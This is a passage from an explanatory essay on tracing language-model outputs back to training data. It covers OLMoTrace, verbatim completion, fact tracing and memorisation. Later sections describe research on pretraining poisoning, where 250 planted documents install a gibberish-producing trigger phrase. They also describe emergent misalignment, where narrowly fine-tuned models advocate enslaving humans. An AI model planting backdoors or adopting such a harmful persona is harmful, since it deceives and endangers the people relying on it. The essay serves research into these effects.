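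The array stores only each suffix's starting position (here 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5), so the index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase appears in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this kind of index to build a public tool for tracing the responses of Ai2's models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all the training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

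1. **Find the longest matching spans.** From each token in the response, the tool finds the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. It looks up the rest of the response in the sorted list. The whole of it is rarely there, but the suffix that shares the longest beginning with it must be next to the place where it would go, so one search is enough. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
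2. **Keep the rare ones.** The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, or about 23 for a response of average length.
3. **Retrieve documents.** It fetches up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten contain the span, it picks ten at random.
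4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents with BM25, the keyword-search formula, using the prompt and response as the query.

The first three steps, which need the most computation, took an average of 4.5 seconds. By comparison, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to calculate the influence of 100,000 documents on one response from a model with a billion parameters. At that rate, the same GPUs would take more than three and a half years to score 3.2 billion documents.

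Liu, Blanton and colleagues present OLMoTrace as a way "to explore where LMs may have learned to generate certain word sequences". They rely on the heuristic that training text which overlaps with an output probably influenced it. But they warn that the documents OLMoTrace finds "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the response, and that users shouldn't treat them as citations or support for it. A document may, for example, quote a claim in order to reject it. Their evaluation tested only whether the documents were on topic, and GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked ones relevant. The heuristic may often be right, but this evaluation provides no evidence about causes.

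### Matches that explain little

Text that people write without copying from a corpus also matches it in many places. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing corpus documents that overlapped heavily with the human-written ones. At the median position in the human-written documents, the previous six tokens appeared together somewhere in the corpus. So we should expect many short matches in a model's output, regardless of what the model learned from the matching documents. Long matches with rare words are more informative, which is a good reason for OLMoTrace's second step.

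A passage can also be in the training data without having a lasting effect on how well the model predicts it. In their run of ten simultaneous experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted new batches of text at chosen steps and tracked the loss on them. The loss on a batch fell sharply when the model trained on it and was lowest about 25 steps later. It then rose to about the level of a model that had never trained on the batch. The batch may still have affected the model in other ways.

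Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Questions that appeared four times raised the model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, while those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. An exact-match search would find both sets of questions, so the number of copies is more informative than whether a match exists.

If the corpus contains many copies of a passage, each one probably matters less. In one of Liu, Blanton and colleagues' examples, a model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace retrieves ten documents with those words. Thousands of other pages may state the same fact, which would make each of the ten redundant. When OLMoTrace picks the ten at random from a larger set of matches, they are no more likely to have caused the answer than the ones it left out.

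### Completions without a match

A model can also reproduce a passage word for word when its training data contains no exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every 50-token sequence that had been completed this way from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

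They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The table shows how many of the deleted sequences the new models still completed.

| Model size | Sequences deleted | Exact copies removed | Shared runs of 20 removed | Shared runs of 10 removed | Shared runs of 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
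| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Most of the sequences that survived exact removal seem to have had near-duplicates in the data. Removing shared runs of 20 tokens deleted only about 0.6% of the corpus but reduced completions from around 40% to less than 10%. For example, a genealogy website used the same paragraph of questions about a family's origin and crest for thousands of surnames. Deleting the paragraph for one surname leaves the others, and the model can fill in the name from the prompt. Famous passages such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also appear in many slightly different versions.

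In other cases, the remaining text shared only short phrases with the deleted sequence. For example, an essay-writing service repeated an advertisement with a different essay title in the middle, which broke the match into shorter runs. The strictest filter mainly left predictable patterns, such as multiplication tables, the alphabet and lists of consecutive dates. One remaining sequence listed the first US presidents with their years in office, which a model could piece together from other text about them.

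The team searched for near-duplicates of six randomly chosen sequences and found some for all six. This is a small sample, but the results of the filters agree with it. The team found no sequence that required what it calls creative generalisation. The experiment therefore shows that the text responsible for a completion needn't contain the completion, but not that models can reproduce arbitrary text without training on anything like it.

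OLMoTrace would handle many of these cases better than a search for the whole sequence, because it also reports partial matches. It would help little with the roughly 1,650 sequences that the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed under the strictest filter, which should have removed every matching run of five or more tokens. That filter also deleted 31% of the corpus, so the model may have lost some completions because it had less text to learn from.

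In a second experiment, the team spread each passage over many training examples. They took recent texts that existing models couldn't have memorised and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different tokens each time. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original passage exactly, although no copy contained more than fragments of it. Removing any one copy would probably have made no difference. When the team instead gave the models short chunks of a passage surrounded by random tokens, the models mostly failed to join the chunks together.

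### Why the replication found 74.4%

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-removal experiment while retraining OLMo-2-1B. They chose 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens that a checkpoint of the original model could complete and replaced every exact copy in the training data with other text. The new model still completed 74.4% of them, compared with about 40% in the earlier study.

The number of deleted sequences may explain part of the gap. Suppose a software licence appears in 500 versions that differ only in the author's name, and the original model can complete them all. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed everything their model completed, so they would have deleted every version. Bordt and Pawelczyk would have deleted only the few versions in their sample, leaving hundreds from which the new model could learn the licence.

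The texts also differed. Many of the sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorised were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to have many near-duplicates. The model also trained on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many as in the earlier study, so its training data probably included more of those near-duplicates. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The share of sequences that survive exact removal depends heavily on the corpus and on what else the researchers remove, so neither figure is a general rate for language models.

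### Finding the source of a fact

Facts are a useful intermediate case, because many differently worded documents can state the same fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a model on sentences from Wikipedia, selected facts that it had learned during fine-tuning, and tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences that stated those facts.

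The measure of success was the mean reciprocal rank. For each fact, a method scores 1 if the first correct sentence is at the top of its list and ¼ if it is in fourth place. BM25, which doesn't use the model, averaged 0.78. The best combination of gradients and internal representations averaged 0.68, even though it only had to rank a short list that was certain to include the right sentences.

The order reversed on invented facts about numbered entities, where the gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. In these facts, the same entity might appear as "entity-4" in one sentence and "IV-entity" in another. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the gradient method did worse on real facts: the model may have partly known them before fine-tuning, leaving only a weak gradient, and the influence may have been spread over many similar sentences.

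Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, moved the test to pretraining. They developed TrackStar, the gradient method that Sindlinger and colleagues later tested on grammar, and used it to search all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, which matches texts by meaning, on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact.

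They also tested whether the passages affected the model, with what they call a tail-patch test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They did this separately for each of the ten highest-ranked passages and averaged the results.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
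|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction about two and a half times as much. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, those already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

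This is good evidence that stating a fact is different from changing a prediction, but the tail-patch test doesn't show which passages taught the model the fact. It measures the effect a passage would have on the finished model, and a passage that taught the model a fact early in training could have little effect now. The test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar's score is based on the product of two gradients, which estimates the effect of one more training step. Chang and colleagues chose the test because retraining the model without the passages would have taken too much compute.

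Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved suggest how a model might guess a fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital, Addis Ababa, which was correct. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave only the writer's birthplace, Amsterdam. Some other passages were plainly irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

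As models grew larger and trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to the passages that stated the facts. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. The improvement could also occur because better models have less noisy gradients.

Keyword search sometimes finds causes better than influence scores do. Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sentences with reflexive pronouns that they had filtered out. BM25, a keyword search method, found them every time, far more often than any influence method did. The cause in this case was a group of sentences with a few distinctive words, which are easy to search for.

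But on facts, BM25 did worse than the best influence method. Chang and colleagues used different queries, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. Sindlinger and colleagues scored the difference between a true statement and a false one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The shared words cancel out, so BM25 just retrieves sentences about France.

Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with EK-FAC on 100 responses from OLMo-2-1B, using a sample of 100,000 documents. On average, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance. When the researchers used plain gradients without curvature, the overlap fell to 1%. They didn't retrain any models, so the comparison doesn't show which method comes closer to identifying the documents that caused the responses.

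### Abilities may have no text to match

When a model states a fact, we can at least search the corpus for documents that state it too. A few-shot answer often gives us nothing comparable to search for. In the earlier prompt of English words and their French translations, for example, the answer is "lait". Searching for that word would find recipes and other French pages, some of which may have helped the model learn the word, but they wouldn't explain how it inferred from two examples that it should translate "milk".

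An unusual task may have no match of any kind in the corpus. Suppose the examples in a prompt spell each word backwards and add "zq", so that "lamp" becomes "pmalzq". Even if that string appears nowhere in the corpus, the ability could still have a source in the data. XML files and database records sped up the formation of induction heads, which suggests that text with completely different words can teach a model to follow the pattern in its prompt.

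Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can help people understand how models learned arithmetic. In their example, a model correctly solves a mathematics competition problem, and one step of its solution appears word for word in its later training data. That step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may well have memorised the calculation, but the match doesn't explain how the model arrived at it as the one the problem required. Evidence about that has to come from changing the training data, as in the removal experiments of *MathaMAGICal*.

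Anders and colleagues suggest using keyword search to find candidate documents and then ranking them by influence, which would save a lot of compute. This seems sensible for facts and quotations, but it could fail badly for abilities. Keyword search would miss a document that shares no important words with the prompt or response, however much that document had helped the model. Searching for structure would be better. Researchers have done this by writing filters for grammatical constructions, but they still had to retrain the model to find out whether the sentences they found mattered.

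### What matching is good for

Exact-match tracing is useful for questions about the text itself. A long match with unusual words is strong evidence that a model is repeating something from its training data, especially if few documents contain it. For most pretraining documents, OLMoTrace also gives the address of the original web page, so the user can check whether a claim is out of context or comes from an unreliable site.

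Developers also use matching to find contamination, meaning test questions that were in the training data. A match is a good reason to exclude a question or examine it more closely, even if the model can no longer produce the answer. Finding no match is weaker evidence that a test is clean. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could train on altered copies of a test and still pass a check for shared runs of text.

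Small edits also make computer code harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original source of code after someone had renamed its variables. Each new name breaks a matching span, so longer pieces of code split into short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 its mean reciprocal rank was about 0.30 to 0.45 lower than a competing method's. Removing variable names before searching might help, but only if the rest of the code is distinctive enough to identify its source.

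## Behaviours that a few documents can produce

Some behaviours depend on very little of the training data. If only one page in a corpus gives the date of a village fair, a model that can state the date probably learned it from that page. Attribution to individual documents works best for rare items like this. It is hard to credit particular documents with few-shot learning, because nearly any text can help a model learn to use the examples in its prompt.

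### Memorisation and the long tail

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much an image classifier's answer depends on a single training example. Their memorisation score for an image is the probability that the classifier labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. A score near 1 means that the classifier rarely labels the image correctly when trained only on the rest of the data.

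Feldman had argued that good models have to memorise, because natural data have a "long tail" of rare cases. Suppose a collection contains thousands of photographs of ordinary cats and one of a hairless cat. A classifier that doesn't learn from that one photograph will probably misclassify other hairless cats. But with only one example, nothing in the data distinguishes a rare kind of cat from a mislabelled photograph, so a classifier that does well on rare kinds will also memorise some mistakes.

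Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, for which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to text. For each of three corpora, they trained 400 small language models on random quarters of about two million documents. Most of the held-out news articles they tested received almost no influence from any single document. A few had one or two strong sources, usually near-copies. In the strongest pair they show, the two articles had identical text, and training on one raised the models' token prediction accuracy on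 the other by 38 percentage points. These models went through their data 60 times, so they probably memorised much more than a model that trains on each document once.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, made similar measurements in a larger model. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each with five versions of its answer that differed by a token or two.

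| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in loss on a record from training on it | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true one (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

For a unique record, one training example had far more influence than any other. When a record had near-duplicates, several examples shared the influence. Each had a smaller effect, but the models reproduced the answers much more closely. Because of the redundancy problem, these results support attribution to a single document only for text with few close copies. Each record also made up about 0.1% of a model's fine-tuning data, a far larger share than a document has in pretraining.

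### A trigger that appears nowhere else

A small group of documents can also give a large model a new behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using three seeds per setting. With 250 planted documents, models of every size acquired the behaviour, but with 100 they didn't. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

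The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and we might expect this to dilute the planted documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example. Another likely reason is that the rest of the corpus had nothing to say about the trigger. Suppose a model learns what follows a phrase from how often each continuation appears. If k documents continue it one way and n continue it differently, the first continuation has a share of

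k / (k + n).

If the phrase appears only in the planted documents, their share of the documents containing it is 100%, however large the corpus is. If a million other documents contain the phrase and continue it normally, the share of 250 planted documents is only about 0.025%.

Few-shot learning has no such isolated trigger, so adding or removing 250 ordinary documents would change it very little.

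### The set and its members

This experiment is strong evidence that the planted set caused the behaviour, but it doesn't trace the behaviour to any one document. Souly and colleagues also trained models with 500 planted documents, which acquired the behaviour too. Since 250 were enough, removing any single document from the 500 would probably have changed almost nothing. The team generated all the documents by the same procedure, so a Shapley division would give each about the same credit, and we would learn little from it except that each document belongs to the set.

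Someone investigating such a model may not need a score for each document. If they know the trigger phrase and have the corpus, they can find every document that contains it with an exact search, then retrain without any of them. Finding the documents is much harder if they don't know the trigger.

### Emergent misalignment

A small set of documents can also produce behaviour much broader than its own content. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" refers to the spread from a narrow task to other areas, not to an ability that appears with scale.

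*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reproduced emergent misalignment in four open-weight models by fine-tuning them on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice on medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to general questions were misaligned, depending on the model and subject, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same field.

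The fine-tuning data clearly caused this change, but the models had probably learned most of what they needed for it in pretraining. When the researchers artificially strengthened one internal feature associated with a harmful persona, up to 62% of answers became misaligned, without any misaligned fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly made the models adopt a persona they could already produce. Tracing the behaviour therefore involves finding both the fine-tuning examples that triggered the change and the pretraining documents that shaped the persona.

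Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for the fine-tuning examples. Ordinary influence functions estimate an example's effect on one particular answer, so they tend to favour text with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on that answer with

f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the model's internal activity at one layer when it processes the text x, and v is a direction in that activity associated with a trait, such as "evil". The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait.

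They tested it on four fine-tuning sets in which half of the examples were harmful. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait, and this worked better with scores from Concept Influence than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning on only the top 10–20% sometimes produced more of the trait than fine-tuning on the full set. Part of that increase may come from leaving out the benign half. These are again group effects, so they show that the ranking is useful but not that any one example mattered.

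A simpler method did best on a real set of conversations with an assistant. It scores each example by how strongly the example activates v, which needs no gradients and is about 20 times faster. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as using all the data, and reduced the harm score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. A developer who only wants to filter data may therefore not need to estimate influence.

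To find relevant pretraining documents, researchers in the August 2026 study of persona features ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features that could cause misalignment. The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic commentary. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

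However, fine-tuning on the human-written text did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate in the main experiments was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages had a stronger effect, with a misalignment rate of 10.4% in one model, compared with 4.0% for synthetic pairs based on random pages. So the content of the pages made some difference, but the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing did too.

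The researchers call their attribution "correlational". A story about a villain will activate a villain feature whether or not it helped to create that feature. To find out whether it helped, they would have had to add or remove such stories during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

### Toxicity: documents or tokens

Toxic language is an intermediate case because it is a narrower target than few-shot learning but appears in many documents. In *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), penalising selected tokens reduced toxicity several-fold, far more than removing the most influential documents did. Matlin and colleagues call this a "granularity mismatch". A document's influence score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so hundreds of harmless words in a long article can mask a few toxic ones.

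The document was a poor unit of attribution here, but the two methods also differed in other ways. The token method subtracts each token's influence on non-toxic text, and it trains the model to avoid the selected tokens instead of just leaving them out. Results for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters help separate these effects. For each prompt, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 completions and recorded the highest toxicity score on a scale from 0 to 1.

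| Change to training | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 58% |
| Replace documents containing banned words | 0.44 | 42% |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 0.36 | 33% |
| Ignore the selected tokens | 0.30 | 26% |
| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.14 | 9% |

Replacing whole documents worked fairly well when a classifier chose them, so the influence ranking partly caused the poor result with documents. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers also used it to measure toxicity. Ignoring the selected tokens did only a little better. Much of the several-fold reduction came from the penalty, which does more than undo what the model learned from those tokens.

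### When a few documents are enough

Attribution to a few documents works best when the relevant text is rare and nothing else in the corpus can replace it. The second condition matters because a model may be able to infer a fact from text that never states it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents related to particular facts. Adding them generally helped models learn the facts and removing them generally hindered learning, but some models learned a fact even after the researchers had removed the documents they identified as relevant.

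A few documents are also more likely to produce a behaviour when it is narrow, such as recalling one date or responding to one phrase. In emergent misalignment, which may look like an exception, 5,400 examples seem to have redirected abilities that the model already had. The same examples would be much less likely to teach an untrained model to write fluent malicious advice.

Late exposure should help too, because later training has less time to overwrite what the model learned. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) inserted a 194-token passage once, at step 200 of 9,536, while training GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. Fifty steps later, the models predicted the passage better by about 0.04 nats, with all eight seeds and for both passages tested. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. But for one passage, the final test could reliably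 detect only effects of about 0.08 nats or larger, so it might have missed the original effect even if none of it had faded.

Documents seen late in training can have only a small advantage if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents seen early in the final training stage kept at most about 21% of their peak effect. But they affected the finished model about as much as later documents did, probably because they had changed the weights more at first.

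Repetition has a clearer effect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. Most papers became individually detectable between four and eight exposures. But packing the exposures together may not help. When Souly and colleagues put more planted documents into each batch, the models needed more of these documents to acquire the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates.
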